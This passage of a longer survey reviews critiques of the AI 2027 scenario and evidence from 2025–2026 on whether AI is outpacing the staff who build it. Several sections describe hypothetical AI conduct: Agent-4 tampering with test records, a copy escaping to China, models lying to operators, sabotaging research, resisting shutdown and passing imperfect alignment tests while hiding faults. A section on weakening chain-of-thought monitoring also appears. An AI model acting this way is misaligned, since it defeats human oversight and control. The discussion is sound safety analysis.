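SE Gyges thinks the scenario follows OpenAI's pitch to investors. By SE Gyges's account, OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024, spent about $9 billion, and was trying to raise $40 billion more. Such a company needs investors to believe that its research will soon produce something far more profitable than chatbot subscriptions, which is what happens in AI 2027. SE Gyges suspects that Kokotajlo absorbed OpenAI's view of the future while working there and can't imagine a different one, but doesn't accuse him of promoting the company on purpose.

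The obvious reply is that investors don't usually want to hear that the product may kill everyone, and AI 2027 says its writers hope it won't come true. SE Gyges answers that people who leave a religion often keep most of its beliefs and object only to how the church behaves. That may be so, and it would explain why someone might believe in automated research on thin evidence, but it can't show that the evidence is thin. OpenAI would profit from AIs that replace researchers whether or not such AIs are possible.

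One of SE Gyges's substantive points is that OpenBrain's lead of 3 to 9 months over its American rivals is convenient and unsupported. A LessWrong reader thought SE Gyges was wrong to treat OpenBrain as a code name for OpenAI, but agreed that the lead stands out. SE Gyges was largely right about the lead, since the AI Futures Project later judged its estimate of it too high.

Another objection is that the scenario depends on many things going as described, and each one that arrives late or works less well makes everything after it less likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team accepted this drawback because it thought specific possibilities were worth working through in detail. That is a fair defense of the format, but it doesn't make the whole sequence any likelier, and the staff become redundant late in it. One of the scenario's authors, writing in *AGI probably not 2027*, disagreed with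 most of SE Gyges's critique but praised Gyges for reading the whole scenario closely, and wished more critics would write their own scenarios.

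## Disputes over how the staff would behave

A reader can accept all of AI 2027's claims about the speed of AI progress and still doubt how it portrays OpenBrain's employees. In the scenario, they notice the warning signs, write memos about them and mostly keep working. Some critics think real staff would catch and fix more problems than this, while others think they would do worse and that the slowdown ending portrays them far too favorably.

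### Many small releases

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects the staff to do better than they do in the scenario. In an online exchange with Kokotajlo, he predicted that several companies would keep training and releasing models quickly. Instead of one Agent-4, there would be a long series of models, each only a little more capable than the last and, if people in his job do it right, better aligned. He agreed with part of the scenario, having warned in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) about a company that has no competitors and uses its models only internally.

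Barak defends this view at more length in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which discusses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that developers must align an AI before it can kill everyone, and then rely on that alignment in conditions they could never test. The book's supporters compare this to making a colleague named Bob the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he can be trusted with the country. Barak replies that there would be many Bobs, who would start with an intern's work and move up to managing teams. To surprise everyone at the end, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly at every stage while still failing at other tasks. He thinks it is much more likely that failures would appear early and grow, and that if it all went wrong, people would have had "many shots and missed them all".

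That describes AI 2027 fairly well, since the staff notice Agent-3's dishonesty and patch it. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the same book, treats AI 2027 as a view in which people get plenty of chances to catch the AIs over a period of years, though OpenBrain's staff get about six months between the first attempts to align Agent-3 and the committee's vote. Barak mostly agrees with the scenario that there would be warnings, but disagrees about what the staff would do with them.

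Kokotajlo answered that companies don't have perfect tests for alignment and probably won't for some time. Suppose a model has ten serious faults and the company's tests can detect seven. If the staff fix those seven, the model gets a perfect score with three faults left. If the next round of training adds two more faults that the tests can't detect, the score stays perfect while the model gets worse. Kokotajlo thinks something like this is likely, because heavier training by reward tends to distort a model's fairly benign initial character.

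Releasing models in smaller steps would give the staff only limited help. OpenBrain already updates Agent-2 every day, so its models also improve between numbered versions. From March to September 2027, the progress multiplier rises from 4 to 50. If OpenBrain had spread that increase over twelve releases, one every two weeks, each would have had a multiplier about 23 percent higher than the last. The staff could have traced a new fault to a recent change more easily, but they would still have had only six months to understand all the changes. Barak also expects progress to follow METR's trend instead of exploding, and his optimism about the staff depends heavily on that expectation.

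His point about releases is stronger. Outside users try things that a safety team of ten would never think of, and OpenBrain loses this testing when it doesn't release its best models.

Barak allows that people might "explain away" the failures. He worries more about partial success than total failure, since a company could align its models well enough to deploy them and discover the exceptions too late. One commenter on the non-review thought companies were already patching failures one at a time without fixing the underlying problem. Another warned that researchers who try to drive a failure rate to zero will mistake a falling rate for progress. A commenter on *Machines of Faithful Obedience* found it plausible that companies in a race would deploy AIs they had already caught sabotaging research. The main question is whether staff who see a failure can find its cause, which can't be determined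 by counting the failures they catch.

### Staff who would do worse

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded to the scenario within a week, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). Writing only for himself, he agreed with most of it, including the probable catastrophe, but expected people to be less sane than it depicts. He thought that by August 2027 several AIs at the level of Agent-3 would have lied to their operators or tried to escape, and that almost no one except alignment researchers would care.

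He found it "spot-on" that the alignment team's urgent memos join a pile that OpenBrain is already ignoring, and he attributed this to the ambiguity of the warnings. A model that behaves terribly on some days and cooperates well on others will remind its managers of a difficult employee, so they will try to manage it better. This seems especially likely at OpenBrain, where every researcher has been managing AIs since January.

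Harms also expected some employees, and even some leaders, to start wondering whether the AIs are people with rights. In AI 2027, the argument inside OpenBrain is mainly about danger and the race with China. If Harms is right, a safety team that wanted to suspend Agent-4 might also have to persuade colleagues who thought that doing so would wrong the AI.

He was more generous about the engineers. He doubted that AIs would fully automate coding in March 2027, because much of coding is telling the machine what you want. He expected engineers to keep writing formal tests and to read a lot of the code themselves rather than rely on an AI's account of it. Engineers who still did this in the summer would understand more of the work than OpenBrain's staff do in the scenario.

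Harms's other complaint is that the story is "unrealistically smooth". No war, scandal or strange new law interrupts it. He compares this to planning a building project by imagining each step going normally, and notes that surprises can delay a project much more than they can speed it up. Lifland made a similar point on AXRP. If something crazy has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, writers who always pick the most likely outcome will never include it, although the chance of it happening within two years is about 52 percent. The team tried to avoid this, but Lifland thinks it probably should have added more crazy events. An interruption could give the staff time to catch up with the research, or leave their leaders too busy to read a memo.

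### Close rivals

Harms called it "very wrong" to imagine one company leading its competitors by three months or more. He argued that researchers talk at parties and take what they know to new employers, whatever they have signed. Companies also publish results, spy on each other, and have to release models to attract investors and talented staff. He doubted that OpenBrain could maintain a strong silo, since employees and CEOs alike love to talk about success. The May dismissals are meant to stop such talk, but Harms didn't expect Silicon Valley's culture to change that much. If he is right, secrecy would be much less of a reason for the staff to lose track of the research.

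Kokotajlo told Harms that he too had come to see the race as closer, though he still thought one company might regain a lead of a couple of months. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI had probably been ahead when they began writing in early 2024 because it had started using large amounts of compute earlier. By the time that lead looked doubtful, changing that part of the scenario would have meant changing the whole story.

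Barak and Harms both expect several companies to be close competitors, but Barak thinks frequent releases will expose faults, while Harms thinks the competition will keep the companies from acting on them. Lifland thinks the public would learn sooner what the companies had built, but companies that distrust each other would race harder. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and AI 2027 is little help because its OpenBrain has neither close American competitors nor frequent releases.

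### Luck in the slowdown ending

Harms wrote that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". One is that powerful people take misalignment seriously at all. In his experience, how worried people are depends mostly on what they believed beforehand. He thought leaders who are used to leading humans would ask for better oversight of Agent-4, whereas the ending depends on them giving up Agent-4 and building a different kind of mind. He also thought a country that went back to weaker models would be overtaken.

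Harms raised a more technical objection about the alignment team. He approved of OpenBrain not training Safer-1's reasoning to look nice, but pointed out that people who select hard for models that seem safe are still rewarding the appearance of safety. Kokotajlo made a very similar argument to Barak about imperfect tests, and it also counts against Kokotajlo's own happier ending.

The authors don't really dispute this. Lifland said they tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were too short to solve alignment, but couldn't make the politics realistic. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the slowdown ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

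### When the AI resists

Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down in the slowdown ending. Harms objected that Agent-4 would have foreseen the danger and prepared for it. Lifland explains that a misaligned AI has good reasons to stay at the leading company, which has most of the compute it needs and whose managers, under pressure to hand over decisions, will soon give it influence it could never get as a fugitive. That explains why Agent-4 wouldn't leave early, but not why it would do nothing when it was about to be shut down. Kokotajlo has since admitted it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

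Steven Veld, a scholar in a training program for AI safety researchers, explored the alternative in the follow-up scenario that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026. In it, OpenBrain has close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 prepares for being exposed. The alignment researchers circulate their memo as before, but by the time the public hears of it, a copy of Agent-4 has reached China without anyone at OpenBrain noticing.

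The American government then does much better than in the race ending. The President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model to test each other, and in a week they run hundreds of tests that people would have needed months to devise. Elaris's model correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. Agent-4 has tampered with the records and casts suspicion on its accuser, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. But copies of it survive elsewhere and go on to bargain with governments.

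In AI 2027, the committee's vote is a real chance to stop Agent-4. In Veld's version, the people in charge make the right decision on uncertain evidence but are still too late. They would have had to act before Agent-4 was involved in the company's security, when the safety team had much less evidence to show them. The worried researchers would therefore need rules agreed in advance more than a persuasive memo.

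The rivals also show that a company in a race can choose differently from OpenBrain. Elaris tries neuralese, finds that it hides bad behavior, and stays with readable reasoning for some months to protect its reputation for reliability. It adopts neuralese only when it falls too far behind, and by then it has better tools for looking inside the model. After NeuroMorph's model causes four deaths in a hospital, the company raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 4 to 9 percent, while OpenBrain stays at 3 percent. Veld assumes that alignment is slightly easier than AI 2027 does, so the success at Elaris isn't all due to better staff. One reader thought even this was too generous to people and expected the public to forget the hospital deaths after a day in the news.

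Another critique, *AI 2027 Response*, argues that the race ending makes alignment too easy for Agent-4. It estimates only a 7.4 percent chance that Agent-4 could solve alignment well enough within a month to hand power to Agent-5. If Agent-4 had to stall for longer, the staff would have more time, though they might struggle to tell deliberate stalling from real difficulty.

### The vote, the leak and the protests

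*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* says its writer, a software developer, had never seen the White House spot a problem, devise a plan, gather ten people and complete a vote within a month. It suggests imagining instead that the President consults nine people privately and follows the majority. The plot would still work, but the 6–4 result would then be advice to one man, and the researchers who brief the committee would have less influence than the last person he talked to. Harms found a committee of this kind plausible.

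The developer also thought a president would be too busy to start taking geopolitical advice from an AI in the middle of a term, and that an adviser might consult it instead. That makes little difference if the adviser passes on what the AI said. In Lifland's account, people have sensible reasons to defer to the AIs. Those who use them get visibly better results, everyone else feels pressure to follow, and within months the AIs are making nearly all the strategic decisions.

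Harms found the whistleblower's leak plausible but doubted it would have much effect. He imagined that serious people would call the newspaper hyperbolic, the company's public relations department would agree with them, and the President would make other news. In the scenario, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the leak, and Harms pointed out that the vast majority do not. His doubt is a problem mainly for the slowdown ending, where public pressure helps decide the vote.

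The employees' protest against replacing the CEO has drawn less criticism. Harms agreed that loyalty to companies and their CEOs would be a major obstacle for a government trying to take control. If so, the scenario may be right that the staff act together only once, in support of their CEO.

### What players did

Kokotajlo's team has watched many people act out these decisions in its tabletop exercises. Harms asked for statistics on how the games ended, but the public evidence is mostly remarks and individual accounts. In Veld's scenario, months of upheaval lead to a grand treaty. Kokotajlo wrote that this felt a bit too fast and too optimistic to him, but he took it seriously because such things happen "quite often" in the exercises.

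One player described two games. In the first, the American government was more alarmed and more competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was alarmed, the American side behaved as the players thought it really would, and the AIs won easily. The American companies tested their AI, but mostly for flagrant misbehavior, which it was careful to avoid. This is what Kokotajlo argues in his reply to Barak, although the person playing the AI presumably knew the argument. The player also concluded that once AIs passed some level of ability, everyone important would need one as an adviser, but doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

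The exercises have little room for ordinary employees. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalls that one player represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round stood for a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined its values, so the safety team could not have changed them by being more careful. In the other player's second game, a power struggle broke out inside an American company, and it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. Those people would be employees, so the game gives one of the few hints of what power the staff might have. The scenario doesn't use it.

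### Whether the story needs careless people

Sensible people could reason correctly from the same memo and still disagree about whether to keep Agent-4. To use invented numbers, suppose a hostile model would show September's warning signs 90 percent of the time and a harmless one 30 percent of the time, since OpenBrain's tests often give false alarms. After reading the memo, a researcher who began with a 10 percent suspicion that Agent-4 was hostile should be at 25 percent, while an official who began at 2 percent should be at about 6 percent and could vote to keep it.

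Suppose both think that losing the race to China would be half as bad as an AI takeover, and that a pause would raise the chance of losing by 40 percentage points. Leaving aside other risks, a pause is worth it if the chance that Agent-4 would take over is above 20 percent (half of 40, because losing is half as bad). If a hostile Agent-4 would certainly succeed in taking over, the researcher votes to stop and the official votes to continue. With a bigger lead over DeepCent, a pause might raise the chance of losing by only 10 points, which would lower the threshold to 5 percent, and both would vote to stop. So uncertain evidence and a close rival are enough to explain the vote, provided some members start out unworried.

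The race doesn't explain all of the leaders' choices. OpenBrain could have brought in outside alignment researchers in the spring instead of waiting for a scandal, and it could have kept Agent-4 out of the company's security work. Either step would have reduced its lead far less than a pause. Even a leader who cared a great deal about the race could have wanted both, if only to keep the best model from being stolen or sabotaged. This part of the scenario does depend on leaders who neglect such precautions. Harms would call that portrayal realistic, or even flattering to the leaders.

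Lifland treats this neglect as variable. He told AXRP about a simple model in which the chance of aligning an AI depends on how much compute goes to alignment and how well the leaders of the company and its alignment team make decisions. He doubts the model would be much use until someone can estimate how much each effort changes an AI's goals. Veld's NeuroMorph has the same difficulty. It more than doubles its safety spending, retrains its AI and gets good results, but its staff still can't rule out that the AI has only become better at hiding.

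## Evidence on whether real staff are being outpaced

Most of AI 2027's critics wrote in 2025, when there were few measurements of how much AI helped the people who build it. By December 2026 there were many more, but the most important ones concern a single company, Anthropic, and depend heavily on judgments by its staff and its models.

### The trial in which AI slowed people down

METR ran the most rigorous study, from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The two sets of tasks should therefore have been about equally hard, so a large difference in time would probably come from the tools.

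According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI, but guessed afterward that it had saved them about 20 percent of their time.

The trial was small, and its participants knew their projects well, so they may have had the least to gain from an assistant without that knowledge. Its measurement of what AI can do is also long out of date. But it still gives a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup, and much of the later evidence consists of such estimates.

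METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) concludes that the results were an unreliable signal. Developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part because they would have had to do some of their work without it. Lifland and colleagues report that the experiment found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because of this selection effect. So the slowdown had probably gone by early 2026, but METR could no longer measure the size of the gain this way.

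### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its technical staff how much faster its models make them, and the answers have risen quickly. Lifland and colleagues trace the reported coding uplift from 1.25 times to 4 times over seven months, ending with an internal survey in April 2026. According to a thread wunan quoted on LessWrong, the median answer for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was 2 times and the mean was over 3. By October 2026 the figure was 12 times, but it came from informal Slack polls answered with emoji.

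In a May review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of such a survey. It thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Individual answers also vary widely, with staff estimates for Opus 4.6 ranging from 30 percent to 700 percent, according to one reader of the AI Futures Project's grading.

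Lifland and colleagues reply that the trend may be informative even if the level isn't. The part of the uplift above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is about three and a half doublings in seven months. If staff exaggerated by the same proportion each time, the doublings would be real. This is reasonable, but the bias could easily have grown too, as colleagues became more excited and Anthropic's models became more famous. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time from two months to about three and a half, because the last model in the series was unusually good for its date.

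In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that respondents to its survey thought AI tools made them 3 times faster, but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because someone who builds three tools in the time it used to take to build one may find that the extra two weren't very useful. The respondents estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, but METR saw tentative reasons to think the answers were too high.

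### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was over 45 times the 2024 level. Because both figures count code, they show that people at Anthropic now type little of the code themselves, but not who decided what to build or how much of the code was worth having. Progress did not also increase 45-fold, since a change that large would be obvious without a careful study.

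The company's other figure bears more directly on whether researchers still matter. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic had its own models rate how far AI had automated the work. Claude counted as leading work even though people supervised it.

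The rise is large, but a model judging how much another model contributed could consistently overestimate or underestimate the contribution. Researchers could also have moved to the other three quarters of the work or started projects they had no time for before, so the 26 percent doesn't mean that a quarter of them had nothing to do. In the scenario, OpenBrain's people keep busy this way until the AIs also become better at choosing projects.

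### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project has twice compared its predictions with events. In February 2026, its staff estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent.

The February average combines very different measures. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best model scored 74.5 percent, below the 85 percent the scenario had predicted for mid-2025. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace in the project's original graph, which contained an error. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the project averaged across categories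 to keep compute from dominating the result.

The prediction that matters most for the staff was how much AI would speed up AI research as a whole. The project scored it lowest, at only 17 percent of the expected pace. One critic argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and that the higher 65 percent figure came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and datacenter construction, which are poor indicators of what AI can do in practice.

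Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that the score was low mostly because they now thought AI had been helping less in April 2025 than they had believed at the time. A lower starting point can greatly reduce the score even if AI's contribution grows as fast as predicted. For example, AI 2027 has AI adding 13 percent to the pace of algorithmic progress in April 2025 and 50 percent by early 2026. Suppose the true figure went from 5 to 20 percent. That is a fourfold increase, slightly more than in the scenario, but measured from the scenario's starting point, the true figure has gained only 7 of the expected 37 points, or 19 percent.

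Both sides had a point. The rate of growth is the better guide to when people might stop mattering, while the level shows how much they matter now. In early 2026, AI was clearly contributing less to real research than to OpenBrain's in the scenario. The critic accepted the clarification and corrected the article.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The next estimate, from METR, was much higher. METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

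METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

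Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4 times. Perhaps the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which made later progress look faster than it was. Or perhaps other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The index also mainly covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

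METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

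The unreleased models strongly suggest a lasting change in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could instead see a single jump, at the model called Mythos. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs.) The unreleased models also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, whose thought experiment about slow corporations had supported AI 2027's argument, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

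### From "twice as fast" to "5 months ahead"

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was "5 months ahead" of AI 2027. They first removed the part of the doubling that METR didn't attribute to AI, which left a pace 1.7 times the historical one (80 percent of a doubling, in multiplicative terms, is 2^0.8, or 1.74). They then asked when AI gives OpenBrain a similar boost in the scenario.

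The 1.7 figure covers all progress in the models' abilities, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with the scenario's AI R&D progress multiplier, which covers only algorithmic progress.

Anthropic's lead over the scenario depends a good deal on how its overall pace is converted into a multiplier. AI 2027 assumes that compute supplies half of normal progress, so an overall pace of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 2.4 on the other half. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, which would put Anthropic only two or three months ahead of the scenario in October. METR's range affects the result even more. With the same conversion, a total speedup of 1.3 times would leave Anthropic about eight months behind the scenario, while 3 times would put it about five months ahead.

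METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not whether they could replace its engineers. A lead in acceleration therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's employees are already in the position OpenBrain's are in the following spring, when OpenBrain has a superhuman coder.

Still, a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the working day. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, goes through the steps in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

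- Training compute is growing at its usual rate, so algorithms have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
- Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms depends on the square root of labor, so people have to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the company can't hire quickly enough to compensate. After some months at the higher pace, the required figure is perhaps 10 times.

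Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten colleagues. If this is right, Anthropic's staff aren't being outpaced the way OpenBrain's are, because AI is speeding up work that they direct. But each of them has to absorb ten days' worth of results every day.

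### How the forecast dates moved

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later after publication, then earlier again. It also changed the milestones, so not all rows of this table are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Takeoff in AI abilities (Kokotajlo); AI better than people at everything (Lifland) | 2028 | About 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
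| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The Automated Coder is an easier target than the scenario's superhuman coder, and a superhuman AI researcher is harder than either. In the November version, a superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if those humans had to work without AI.

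AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to better coding agents and a faster trend in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August they had a method that used coding uplift instead. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI was making coding 2 times as fast, that the gain (the multiplier minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. On those guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he also used other methods.

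Then METR's report came out. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the probability of a 1.7-fold speedup by November had been below 4 percent. In August he had thought a superhuman AI researcher was as likely as not before 2029. Lifland had to move further, since his median for the less capable Automated Coder was still January 2030. Lifland and colleagues now also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. All of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

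Extending the recent trend in research taste gives an arrival date of July or September 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending the staff's self-reported speedups gives mid-2028. Among the full model's runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. The median was later among runs that also had a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026.

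These methods agree fairly well, but most of them use data from Anthropic, and several start from the same METR estimate. Their agreement shows that the conclusion follows from that evidence in more than one way, but it doesn't make the evidence more reliable.

### Replies to the November update

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer but later grew less comfortable with them. His main complaint in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause of faster progress, but not compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times faster without any more help from AI. Tadepalli expects growth in experiment compute to matter about as much as AI does.

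That is a good objection, and it would lower the speedup that Cotra needs from the researchers. It does less to show that the researchers still matter, since by Tadepalli's own account the company is buying those chips partly because AI has made research labor more productive.

Tadepalli also argues that the self-reported speedups have absurd consequences. If AI made each researcher 7 times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models, because one person working 7 times faster is worth far more than seven people who have to coordinate. The 98 percent figure is consistent with counting that person as worth about 49 (7²) researchers working at normal speed. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep using the newest AI. Tadepalli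 calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times faster.

The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because the researchers were comparing the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made them twice as fast, a further 1.3 times would bring the total to 2.6, which is still far below 7 or 12. The question also has the advantage of making people name something they would give up.

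Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind seemed to have caught up in late 2026 despite having weaker internal models than its rivals. If help from a company's own AI were already deciding the race, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind. Even a superhuman AI researcher might take a long time to produce AI that is superhuman at everything, since other fields may need data that is slow to collect. That delay would matter a great deal for the world but hardly at all for OpenBrain's researchers, who become unnecessary once AI is superhuman at AI research.

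In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes forecasts of AI progress using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He compares the length of research task that AI completes 80 percent of the time with the length the forecasts imply. Extrapolating from test scores gives 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that AI 2027's forecast is too high by a factor of over 100 and that the gap is growing.

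If an AI can be relied on for only ten minutes of ordinary research work, someone has to keep checking it. This is the strongest evidence so far that people remain necessary at those companies. It doesn't show that the speedup is small, since an AI that fails often can still save a lot of time when its failures are easy to spot. It also covers little of Anthropic's work, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. The full title of METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

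Others were more alarmed than the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, gave three days of talks that month and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI is on pace for very rapid progress, that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that companies should pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people have started to treat a possibility as the expected outcome.

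### What people now do, and what they are still good for

Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line, which is close to what OpenBrain's researchers do in January 2027. The forecast about coding has held up well, and the doubts that SE Gyges and other critics raised about it look much weaker than they did in 2025. The critics' distinction between coding and research has also held up, since 45 times as much code has come with perhaps twice as much progress.

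The best description of what the managers contribute comes from someone who tried to work without them. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (March 2026), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, reported experiments in which AI agents worked almost alone on very large software engineering (SWE) projects. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each project. The projects suited them because an agent could write tests, see what failed and keep fixing it, so its mistakes rarely ruined the project.

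On a difficult AI research task, the same setup made as much progress as a strong professional would in between a few days and a little over a week. It was bad at finding good ideas, choosing which to pursue and dividing its time among them. It mostly tinkered with what it already had, and it wasted time waiting for experiments. In other projects, the agents chose poor priorities or decided they had finished before trying anything ambitious. Redwood's researcher expected large gains if a person spent 15 minutes every day or so advising the agents, because many of their mistakes were obvious even to someone who hardly knew the project.

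Most research at AI companies either needs expensive experiments or depends on judgment about which ones to run and what they mean. Redwood thought AIs were improving at this kind of work considerably more slowly than at carrying out long tasks, and that at the current rate they were at least several years from matching top experts. This fits AI 2027's guess that research taste would be the last human advantage.

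The November forecast depends on that having changed. In the model runs that match METR's estimate, the typical AI of September 2026 already has the research taste of a median researcher, which is better than Agent-2's in January 2027. The model can't explain the acceleration without this, but nobody has observed it directly. If it's true, half the researchers at a company like Anthropic may already choose experiments no better than its AI does. If experiment compute explains more of the speedup, as Tadepalli thinks, researchers' judgment could stay valuable for longer.

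There is little sign yet of a situation like OpenBrain's in June 2027, when most of the staff have nothing useful to add. A researcher there should be willing to trade nearly all of the human team for the newest model. When asked in 2026, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 40 percent of their human team.

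## Evidence on whether real staff can still follow and stop the work

By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's alignment team is still useful to the company but has no way of telling whether its models are safe. Real safety teams faced similar but milder problems in 2026, and OpenAI twice stopped part of its training because of them. AI 2027 places the worst of these problems between April and October 2027, so events up to December 2026 can only indicate which way the companies are heading.

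### Reading the models' reasoning

The AI Futures Project wrote that its story would be much more hopeful if the AIs that automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English. In late 2026, safety researchers could still read the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of leading models, and they relied on it heavily. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had argued that people could watch this reasoning for signs that a model intended to misbehave. It also warned that the method might be fragile and asked companies to consider how their decisions would affect it.

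The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. In May, AISI had predicted a decline in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with experts.

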